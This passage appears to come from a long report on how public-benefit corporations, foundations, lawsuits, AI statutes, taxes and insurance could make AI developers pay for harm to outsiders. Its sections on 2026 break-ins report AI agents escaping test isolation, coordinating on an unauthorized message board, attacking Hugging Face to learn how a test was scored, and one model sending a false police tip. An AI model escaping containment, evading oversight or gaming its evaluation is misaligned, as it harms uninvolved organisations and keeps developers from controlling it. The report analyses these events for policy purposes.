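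In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord on superintelligence has advocated similar steps across the industry. This is good evidence that one company can influence another on a measure that requires little sacrifice and, unlike a three-month delay, does not risk losing customers.

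There is weaker evidence that one company's delay leads another to delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed training its most powerful models in September, but it did so after one of its own models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. Both companies now favor common limits, which may make a law easier to pass, but neither has promised to delay training because the other did.

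Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to pull others toward better practices, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Each new Anthropic model gives competitors a standard to beat and investors a reason to fund them. He thinks a company in second place can still influence others this way, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession against him, arguing that a company that can lead on safety from second place does not need to build the most capable model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic makes a bad trade, because it encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety, and even its own safety practices are far from adequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they expect Anthropic to like it, which could mislead competitors about what attracts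 staff.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it criticizes. Even if Amodei is sincere, a company in that position has a strong incentive to believe its success is good for the public.

In a reply to StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gives a simple version of the case for staying in the race to develop advanced AI. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60 percent if anyone else does. If Anthropic stops, someone else will develop it, so stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

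This argument treats the 60 percent as fixed, but Anthropic's models may have lowered it by making competitors hurry. Without Anthropic, competitors might have moved more slowly and carefully. If that would have given them an 85 percent chance of success, the public would have been better off without Anthropic in the race. Leaving now may not restore that chance, because competitors already have the money, staff and knowledge to continue. The argument for staying can therefore be right today even if joining was a mistake.

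Every careful company can also make this argument about the next one, including American companies about Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland's group sees the same competition as a reason to pause. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. It wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail.

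## What the record shows about companies with and without the form

The case for keeping a careful company in the race depends on that company behaving differently from the one that would replace it. Thousands of companies outside AI have adopted a public purpose since Maryland passed the first benefit-corporation law in 2010, and they offer some evidence on whether such companies behave differently.

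The Grunin Center confirmed nearly 7,000 benefit corporations from public records in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing in April 2026. The count leaves out Delaware, which publishes no list. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) reports, from Delaware's registrations, more than 6,000 public-benefit corporations (PBCs) by the end of 2024, about 1 percent of the corporations formed there since 2013.

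### Founders choose the form

Founders who choose the public-benefit form may have been different from other founders to begin with, so any difference between their companies and conventional ones may not be due to the form.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 founders care strongly about the public. Half of them choose the PBC form, and so do 50 of the other 800, for the good publicity. Whichever form they choose, founders who care test their products for harm to the public 80 percent of the time, and the others 20 percent of the time.

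| | Companies | Companies that test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBCs | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Conventional corporations | 850 | 230 | 27% |

The PBCs look more than twice as careful, although the form has not changed anyone's behavior.

Warby Parker, which sells glasses, became a PBC when it went public in 2021, according to *PBCs and the Pursuit of Corporate Good* (2022). But it was already giving away a pair of glasses for every pair it sold, so the form cannot explain the gifts.

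Founders may also want the form for reasons that have little to do with generosity. *The Moral Legitimacy That Requires More Rules* (Rocca et al., 2025) surveyed 118 Italian companies that had become benefit corporations. The main reason managers gave was to strengthen the trust of people inside and outside the company, which a company can want because it deserves that trust or because it needs customers.

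Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to become PBCs, but they can compare companies of similar size and age, follow a company before and after it converts, or look for an outside event that changes how many founders choose the form. The best studies of PBCs use these methods, but mostly to explain who invests in the companies rather than whom the companies harm.

### What investors pay for

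Investors have funded PBCs, though critics of the form expected them to avoid companies whose directors may put other interests ahead of profit. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) examined every Delaware PBC they could find that had raised money between 2013 and 2019. The 295 companies had raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 rounds of funding. The biggest investors were mostly profit-seeking firms such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

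Dorff and his co-authors then compared these rounds with about 22,000 rounds in which the same investors had funded other companies. The median PBC round was $2 million, against $2.9 million for the others. The gap was wider among more mature startups ($5 million against $21 million), though that group included only 75 PBC rounds. Investors may have been limiting their risk with an unfamiliar kind of company.

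The newer study by Chen and Mezzanotti is more favorable to PBCs. Of the Delaware PBCs formed between 2013 and 2021, 11.2 percent raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6 percent of other new corporations. Adjusting for year, industry and state shrinks the difference to 2.9 percentage points. The average PBC deal, at $20.3 million, was slightly larger than the average for other companies, but a few huge rounds can greatly raise an average. PBCs were also at least as likely to go public as other companies backed by the same investors.

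These results could still reflect self-selection if the most promising founders liked the form and investors tolerated it. To check this, Chen and Mezzanotti looked at 372 companies that had converted to a PBC and raised venture capital. Nearly 80 percent converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when the investors could usually have blocked the change. So these investors at least accepted the form, and some may have asked for it.

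The strongest evidence comes from laws in more than 20 states that restrict public pension funds from considering environmental and social goals when they invest. Pension funds supply over 30 percent of venture capital, so these laws changed what investors wanted without directly changing what founders believed. After a state passed such a law, the share of its venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2 percent. The share of startups choosing the form fell by a similar amount. States with and without these laws had followed similar trends beforehand.

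Many founders therefore seem to choose the form partly because investors like it, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would do when serving the public's interest would cost the company money. It also means that the form's popularity depends on the political mood. For 2025, the Grunin Center counted 27 new state laws against environmental, social and governance goals and only four in favor. Some of the 27 restricted public investing, while others targeted diversity programs or boycotts of certain industries.

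For someone who has no contract with a PBC, its success in raising money is ambiguous. An investor who expected the board to give up $350 million whenever outsiders stood to lose $950 million would normally pay less for the shares. If profit-seeking funds pay the usual price, they probably expect such sacrifices to be rare. In *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon (2021) say the form adds a stated purpose but leaves control in much the same hands, which gives investors a reason not to worry. Dorff and colleagues say their data cannot show whether PBCs use their status merely to improve their image.

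A public commitment may reduce profits more when a company has large debts. In *Benefit corporation certification and financial performance*, Asma-Arikan and Tosun (2024) studied British companies that had earned B Lab's certificate, which is separate from the legal form. Heavily indebted companies became less profitable after certification than similar companies without the certificate.

### Listed PBCs

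Laureate Education, which runs universities, became the first listed PBC in 2017. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, was the first publicly traded company to convert to a PBC. BlackRock and State Street, two of the world's largest fund managers, supported the change, according to the FT Moral Money Forum's *Stakeholders Incorporated*.

In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) found nineteen listed PBCs up to the end of 2023. He matched each of seventeen of them with twenty conventional Delaware corporations of similar size and time on the market. He expected that if PBCs took their public purpose more seriously than the law requires, their charters would show it.

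Dammann found no PBC charter that made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. PBCs and conventional corporations also had nearly the same number of charter terms that protect a board from shareholder pressure, such as staggered elections. Of the six kinds Dammann counted, the average PBC had 5.06 and the average conventional corporation had 5.00.

Nine of the nineteen PBCs had share classes with unequal votes, which usually keep founders in control. Dammann added the few that required a large majority to drop their PBC status and counted eleven with some protection for their purpose. He reached sixteen by including companies certified by B Lab, and concluded that lawmakers should let PBCs keep experimenting. That count is generous because B Lab certifies past behavior, and founders with extra votes can abandon a mission as easily as defend it. But he found that companies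 whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs used stronger terms, so later charters may improve.

Dammann's evidence on conduct is more limited. He compared environmental, social and governance scores from the data company Refinitiv, which range from zero to one.

| Score | 9 PBCs | 145 conventional corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Environment | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Social | 0.38 | 0.40 |
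| Community | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Governance | 0.32 | 0.39 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With nine companies, Dammann could have missed a real advantage. He also used each PBC's score from the year it first traded as a PBC, which gave the form little time to affect a newly converted company. Many scholars think companies can manipulate such scores.

A PBC's own goals can be easier to check, but they often coincide with its commercial interests. Veeva's *Operating as a Public Benefit Corporation* lists goals such as employing 10,000 people by 2025 and campaigning to end contracts that stop workers from joining competitors. A growing software company would want to hire more people anyway, and would benefit from being able to hire its competitors' staff. Lemonade, an insurer that went public as a PBC in 2020, gives part of its revenue to social causes. These donations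 cost it money but also appeal to customers, and they don't show much about how Lemonade would treat a stranger its business had harmed.

Chen and Mezzanotti found one measurable difference in behavior between PBCs and other startups. PBCs are significantly more likely to file patents on green technology, though no more likely to file patents in general. This benefits outsiders, but the form may not have caused it. Someone who starts a company to make cleaner batteries is likely both to choose the form and to file green patents. Chen and Mezzanotti say it "remains open" whether PBCs keep their social promises.

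### Directors who were free to protect others

Constituency statutes, an older group of laws, avoid much of the problem of self-selection. Many states began to pass them during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s to let directors consider workers, suppliers and others when they sell a company. States imposed these rules on most of the companies, rather than leaving them to adopt the rules to advertise their good intentions. The results are therefore a better guide than any study of PBCs to what ordinary directors do when the law gives them more freedom.

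In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) examined 105 sales of sizable public companies to private-equity firms from 2000 to 2019, in 18 states with such laws. These firms buy companies to resell them at a profit and often cut costs, so workers had good reason to want protection.

In 95 percent of the sales, directors got no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire workers. In the few sales that did include a limit, workers had no right to enforce it. Directors generally won nothing for customers, suppliers, creditors or the environment either. A few buyers made vague promises to keep the headquarters where it was or to continue local charity. Shareholders received well over the market price, and the companies' leaders often got extra payments or a promise of continued employment.

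The study has no comparison group of companies in other states, but this hardly matters, because even if directors elsewhere never protected anyone from layoffs, these laws could have produced such protection in at most about one sale in twenty.

Bebchuk and colleagues considered several explanations for the directors' behavior. The statutes might have been unclear, the Delaware rule on getting the best price might have influenced boards in other states, or directors might have feared that shareholders would reject the deal. They found these explanations unlikely and blamed incentives. Directors gained when the price rose, and every promise to workers made the company worth less to the buyer.

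This evidence is not decisive for PBCs. Constituency statutes only permit directors to consider people other than shareholders, while a PBC's directors must do so. A sale is also an especially hard test, because the directors may never have to deal with the workers again. But a PBC's directors have similar incentives unless someone other than ordinary shareholders chooses them, and the law barely enforces their duty. If Congress required Meta to become a PBC, its directors would probably behave more like the directors in this study than like founders who chose the form because they believed in it.

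### Companies controlled by foundations

If incentives are the problem, a company might treat outsiders better when its controlling owner cannot get rich. Such companies are common in northern Europe, where founders have often given their shares to a foundation. Foundations ultimately own Bosch, Carlsberg, Ikea and Rolex, according to Thomsen and Kavadis's *Enterprise Foundations*.

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for statistical research. They account for an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the country's economic activity, and for most of its stock-market value and spending on research and development, according to *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023).

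*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that, among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, those owned by foundations performed slightly better than the rest. Economists might expect such companies to become lax because they have no profit-seeking owner. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundations keep their companies longer than other controlling owners do. Foundation-owned companies also replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer.

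Self-selection affects these results too, because a founder is more likely to give a foundation a healthy company than a failing one. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a company needs a profit-seeking owner to succeed.

Studies of foundation-owned companies provide much less evidence about effects on the public, because Thomsen and his co-authors measured debt, management and survival, not harm to outsiders. These foundations mainly aim to preserve the company. Long-term owners have reason to worry about future regulation and a damaged reputation, but a long-lived company, such as a brewery, can still pollute a river for a hundred years.

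Some traits that make Danish foundations successful could be weaknesses in AI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation may need to replace leaders who take too much risk, and Danish foundations rarely replace theirs. Danish foundation-owned companies also borrow little, while the leading AI companies need enormous amounts of other people's money. The OpenAI Foundation resembles a Danish foundation more closely than Anthropic's Trust does, because the Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI's business, while the Trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits.

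In one American case, the charity that controlled a company and the local public wanted different things. Milton Hershey left his chocolate company to a trust that supports a school for needy children. In July 2002 the trustees decided to sell control of the company because too much of the school's money was invested in it. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs, and the attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to block the sale. A judge blocked it temporarily, and the trustees abandoned the plan.

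In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured how Hershey's share price responded to a plan by its controlling charitable trust to sell the company. The shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when the trustees announced the plan and fell to $65 after they abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that stopping the sale cost Hershey's owners $2.7 billion, including about $850 million that belonged to the school the trust supports.

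The trustees had no personal claim on the profits, but they still did not protect the town, because their duty was to the school. The attorney general protected the town, but this harmed the interests of the children the trust existed to serve. California's attorney general could face a similar conflict over the OpenAI Foundation.

### Leaving the form or its commitments

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, was certified by B Lab when it went public in 2015. B Lab required certified companies incorporated in Delaware to become PBCs, and Etsy had until December 2017 to do so. By then its business was struggling and it had been through a campaign by activist shareholders. It let the certification lapse, calling conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies".

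This was at least partly true, since Delaware still required a two-thirds vote and no listed company had yet converted. But Etsy's troubles gave its board another reason not to try converting. Dorff and colleagues take the episode as a sign that investors treat the form as a secondary concern. Etsy was never a PBC, so its directors' legal duties did not change.

Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public learned of the change in August 2025, when CNBC reported it.

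Marquis held xAI's polluting supercomputer and offensive chatbot against the PBC form, but both date from after xAI gave up that form. The timing is better explained by xAI's age than by any restraint from the form, since the company was barely a year old when it made the change and had not yet had much opportunity to harm anyone. The same founder controlled xAI before and after, and its public purpose lasted only as long as he wanted it to.

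Such exits seem to be rare among successful startups. Chen and Mezzanotti report that none of the venture-backed PBCs that went public had converted back before or around its listing. This may mean that their founders are committed, or that the form burdens them so little that they have no reason to abandon it.

### Safety grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers on safety. OpenAI became a PBC between the 2025 rounds of grading, which allows a small before-and-after comparison.

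| Company | Legal form in December 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC since October | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a conventional corporation | C− | C |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation | D | D |
| Meta | Conventional corporation | D | D |

The two PBCs had the best grades in December, but OpenAI was already ahead of Google in July, when a nonprofit still controlled it under the old structure. OpenAI and Google then each improved by one step, though only OpenAI had changed its legal form. The two months between that change and the December grades would have been too short for it to have much effect.

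The panel also gives some credit for a company's structure and mission, so being a PBC can slightly raise a company's grade. The gap in grades between Google and Meta, both conventional corporations, is wider than the gap between Google and either PBC. DeepMind's founders were worried about advanced AI before they sold the company to Google in 2014, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, publicly dismissed such fears. The grades seem to match the beliefs of a company's leaders more closely than they match its legal form.

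Even the best grades were mediocre. In July, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, models from four leading developers entered outside organizations' computer systems while the companies were testing the models. Two of the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are PBCs, and the other two, Google and Meta, are conventional corporations.

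OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July is the best-documented incident. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported a similar break-in by a Meta model in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

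These numbers cannot be used to rank the four companies, because a company that runs more tests will have more accidents, and one that searches its records more carefully will find more of them. But the incidents show that neither the PBC form nor a nonprofit parent with the power to halt releases was enough to prevent them.

Commercial position probably explains more. All four companies sell or plan to sell agents that can work for hours without supervision, and they need to know how well those agents can hack before criminals find out. They test quickly because their competitors do. The organizations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part, and better containment would have slowed the developers down while mainly protecting outsiders.

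The companies' responses differed more than the accidents did. Anthropic called its models' behavior misaligned, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding more unintended actions on real websites. In one case, a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to find and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

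Anthropic's openness fits its stated purpose, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and hiding such problems from investors could have led to lawsuits. OpenAI had restarted its tests after its agents brought down one of the company's servers. Both companies are PBCs, so their legal form cannot explain why they acted differently.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

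Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of the company's motives, because the Pentagon penalized it for its position. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems.

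In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Most of the people these limits would protect have no contract with Anthropic. The company's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and the designation also threatened its business with other companies that work for the military. Anthropic may at first have expected the Pentagon to compromise, so its first refusal is only moderate evidence of conviction. Its continued refusal after the designation is stronger evidence.

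The PBC form made this choice somewhat safer, since the directors could openly say they were protecting the public. But a conventional board could probably have defended the same decision as good for the company's reputation and for keeping staff. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, as Anthropic's talks were collapsing, and said the agreement contained similar limits. Two PBCs with the same kind of legal duty therefore made different decisions about the same customer.

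The most likely explanation for Anthropic's refusal is its founders' beliefs, and its commercial position made it easier to act on them. The company earns most of its money from businesses, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit. A startup that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income might have signed even if its founders held the same beliefs.

Whether the refusal served the public is also debatable. Anthropic is an unelected company setting limits for a military commanded by an elected government. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that a supplier able to influence its models during military use is a security risk. But Congress has passed few rules on either use, and a company that knows its model makes mistakes may be right not to let it choose whom to kill. Even people who agree with Anthropic's limits may be uneasy that a private company had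 to set them.

Google, a conventional corporation, made a similar choice in 2018. After thousands of employees objected, it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise. The public benefit statement in Anthropic's charter mentions neither weapons nor surveillance, so a later board could drop Anthropic's limits just as easily.

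## How law and public ownership can charge the company

A company's later board cannot drop a legal limit, and competitors usually have to observe it too. Governments can make a company pay for harm after it happens, require precautions beforehand, tax the dangerous activity, or make the company insure against accidents. Founders and governments can also give the public a share of the profits. These methods differ in who puts a price on the harm and what information that requires.

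| Method | Who sets the price | What they need to know | When it acts | Binds competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | The board, or whoever chooses it | The risk, mostly from the company's own staff | Before release | No |
| Liability | A judge or jury | Who caused the harm, and how large it was | After the harm, though fear of a lawsuit works earlier | Yes, if a court can reach them |
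| Regulation | Legislators and officials | Which precautions are worth their cost | Before release | Yes, where the law applies |
| Tax | Legislators | The expected harm | When the company does what the law taxes | Yes, where the law applies |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | The probability and size of claims | When the insurer sets the premium | Yes, where the law applies |
| Share of profits | Nobody | Only the company's value | When the company prospers | No |

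### Lawsuits or safety rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, with regulation, which sets the precautions it must take. Shavell identifies four considerations: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

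Developers know their own models better than officials do, which favors liability over regulation. A company that expects to pay damages can use its knowledge to find the cheapest precaution, while a regulator may demand the wrong one. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this gap in expertise may be greater in AI than in other industries. But developers know little about the rarest dangers, and a regulator who reads every company's accident reports may notice a pattern that no single company could see.

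The case for regulation over lawsuits is stronger because no company could pay for the largest accidents, and because a company that causes harm may never be sued. If criminals use an AI model to write a virus that shuts down a hospital, the patients may never learn which model the criminals used. If victims can trace only a fifth of such attacks to a developer, even a very rich developer expects to pay for at most a fifth of the harm.

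Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because courts act only when someone sues, while inspectors also have to visit safe companies. This difference matters less for advanced AI, because so few companies build it that inspecting all of them closely would cost very little compared with a $100 billion accident.

Liability suits harms that are fairly small and easy to trace, such as when a chatbot libels a named person, while regulation suits rare disasters. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both is generally better than using either alone.

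Suppose two developers can each earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model now instead of spending three months on safety work. One model would cause $1 billion in expected harm and the other $100 million, but the regulator cannot tell which model is which.

| Policy | Dangerous model | Safer model | Gain over releasing both now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers expect to pay for 5% of the harm | Released now | Released now | $0 |
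| A rule delays both models | Delayed | Delayed | $300m |
| Developers expect to pay for half of the harm | Delayed | Released now | $600m |

The rule prevents $1.1 billion of harm but costs the developers $800 million. Liability does better than the rule only if the developers expect to pay for more than 40 percent of the harm. A regulator who doubts that they expect to pay that much could require a short delay for everyone and rely on liability to make the more dangerous company wait longer.

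### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. He relied on two general laws that long predate AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how carefully it tested its models. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community, such as emitting the factory smoke that interested Pigou.

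According to the California Department of Justice, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The complaint argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is the economist's case for charging the company.

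*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The objection is partly fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have had break-ins too. But it supports suing the other companies more than it supports not suing OpenAI.

The state wants civil penalties, an injunction, and abatement (an order to remove the nuisance). Barmann reports that it also wants damages, but the complaint's title does not list them. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. A court can also count misleading statements to the public, which may number in the thousands. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson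 under this law and a related false advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

Abatement can be expensive too. In an earlier nuisance case, a California court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead paint from homes, though they later settled for $305 million. For OpenAI, the most useful order would probably require it to contain its tests better, because penalties go to the government and not to the people whose systems the agents entered.

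Neither of the state's claims depends on the 2025 memorandum in which OpenAI made promises to Bonta, and the opening allegations do not mention it. Bonta could have used it, since it includes binding security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. He may have preferred the general laws because they carry penalties, unlike the memorandum. A victory under those laws would also serve as a warning to Google and Meta, which never signed such a memorandum.

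Suing the Foundation could also hurt the public. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for charity, and if the company paid instead, the Foundation's shares in the company would lose value.

The case also shows how much a court depends on the company for information. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. In Shavell's analysis, OpenAI's better knowledge of its models is an argument for liability, but a judge who cannot obtain that knowledge will struggle to decide what care the company should have taken.

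Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman as a defendant. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI hand over profits from misconduct. A court ordering disgorgement doesn't have to put a dollar value on the harm. If the company in the release example were certain to lose its extra $400 million, it would gain nothing by releasing early. But if it had only a one-in-five chance of losing it, it would still expect to keep $320 million.

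LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a group of safety and consumer organizations sued five leading AI companies on November 12 to halt further development. An order against all five would do more to limit the replacement effect than an order against OpenAI alone. But a judge will probably be reluctant to stop a whole industry without a statute that clearly calls for it.

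### Charging for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would be for the risk the company took, and could be high enough to deter larger accidents.

In the release example, the company's expected damages fall $950 million short of the expected harm. Suppose an early release also brings a one-in-four chance of a small accident that reveals the same danger. If the court added $3.8 billion to the damages for the small accident, the company's expected damages would rise by the missing $950 million. The company has $5 billion in assets, so it could pay the $3.8 billion, although it could not pay for the $100 billion disaster.

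The court would have to estimate how close the small accident came to being a large one, and the company would dispute the estimate. The Constitution also limits punitive damages, which the Supreme Court said in 2003 should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, $3.8 billion would be 380 times the loss. A legislature would therefore probably have to create a separate penalty for the risk.

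### What the AI statutes require

Legislatures have also begun to regulate the leading developers directly. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by The Paypers, compares New York's law with California's and Illinois's.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
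| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | For the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |

The board of a public-benefit corporation (PBC) or a conventional company could have adopted most of these duties voluntarily. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google in 2024 and Meta in 2025. Any board can also hire an auditor, report accidents quickly and promise not to punish employees who raise concerns.

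But a board cannot make its competitors do the same, stop its successors from abandoning the practice, or give itself a regulator that can fine it. The statutes mainly add these three constraints, since the American laws largely leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework and follow it. If the framework of the company in the release example permits an early release, the company can comply with the law and still impose $950 million of expected losses on outsiders.

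A company might profit from breaking its own framework even after paying the penalty. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.3 percent of the $350 million the company gains. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million.

Europe can charge a provider much more, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A company with $20 billion in turnover could therefore owe $600 million. The company would still release early if it thought the chance of that fine was below about 58 percent. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which could cost the company more than the fine.

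These laws may not adequately cover accidents during testing. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that reveal a greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might therefore not have qualified, which may be another reason Bonta relied on older laws. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October.

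Stronger rules would carry their own risks. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that the industry may come to dominate its regulators, that companies may do their research abroad, and that governments in an arms race may be the most dangerous actors. A defense ministry that wants a powerful model quickly has little reason to ask another department to delay it.

### Taxes and compulsory insurance

A tax could charge a company for expected harm even if no accident happens. In the release example, a tax of $950 million on releasing early would make the company wait. But an official has to estimate the risk. If she thinks the chance of an accident is 0.3 percent when it is really 1 percent, she will set the tax at $285 million. The company will pay it, release the model and still expect to be $65 million better off.

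A tax on the computing power a company uses for training would be much easier to calculate. It would raise money and might slow the whole industry. But a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one that trained a model of the same size, so the tax would give neither a reason to spend three months on safety.

Compulsory insurance would leave the estimate of accident risk to an insurer, which would lose money if the estimate was wrong. Suppose the law required the company to carry $45 billion of cover. An insurer that put the chance of an accident at 1 percent would charge at least $450 million to cover an early release, which is more than the extra $400 million the company would earn by releasing early. If the insurer charged little to cover a release after three months of safety work, the company would wait.

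Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, but no AI catastrophe has occurred. They also rely on accidents happening to different customers at different times, whereas one dangerous technique could cause losses at every developer. An insurer that could not tell good safety work from bad might charge every developer the same premium, which would not reward caution.

The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, offers a partial solution. It requires the operator of a large American reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance, and all operators must contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion if an accident costs more. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to want the others to be careful. A similar pool could lead AI developers to inspect one another. However, the Act also limits the industry's total liability, so victims of an accident that exceeded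 the limit would have to ask Congress for help.

### A share of the profits

The OpenAI Foundation already holds a large financial claim for the public, and its board controls the money. The Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $222 billion at the company's June 2026 valuation, up from $130 billion in October 2025, though sales of new shares may have reduced the percentage.

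Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to medical research and "AI resilience", which includes technical work to protect hospitals, banks and power grids. The resilience work could directly reduce harm to outsiders. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that opposed the restructuring, asked Bonta to revisit the deal, which it said did not adequately protect the charitable money (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

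Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its stock to a public-benefit fund. That stake would be worth about $89 billion at the price the shares reached on November 30. ABC News reports that the company's founders have also committed to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Eighty percent of their ordinary shares alone would be worth about $112 billion at the offer price.

A founder who gives away her own money can normally choose the recipients. The fund's independence will depend on who chooses its grants. If Anthropic's directors or founders choose them, the public will receive money without gaining any say over the company or the fund.

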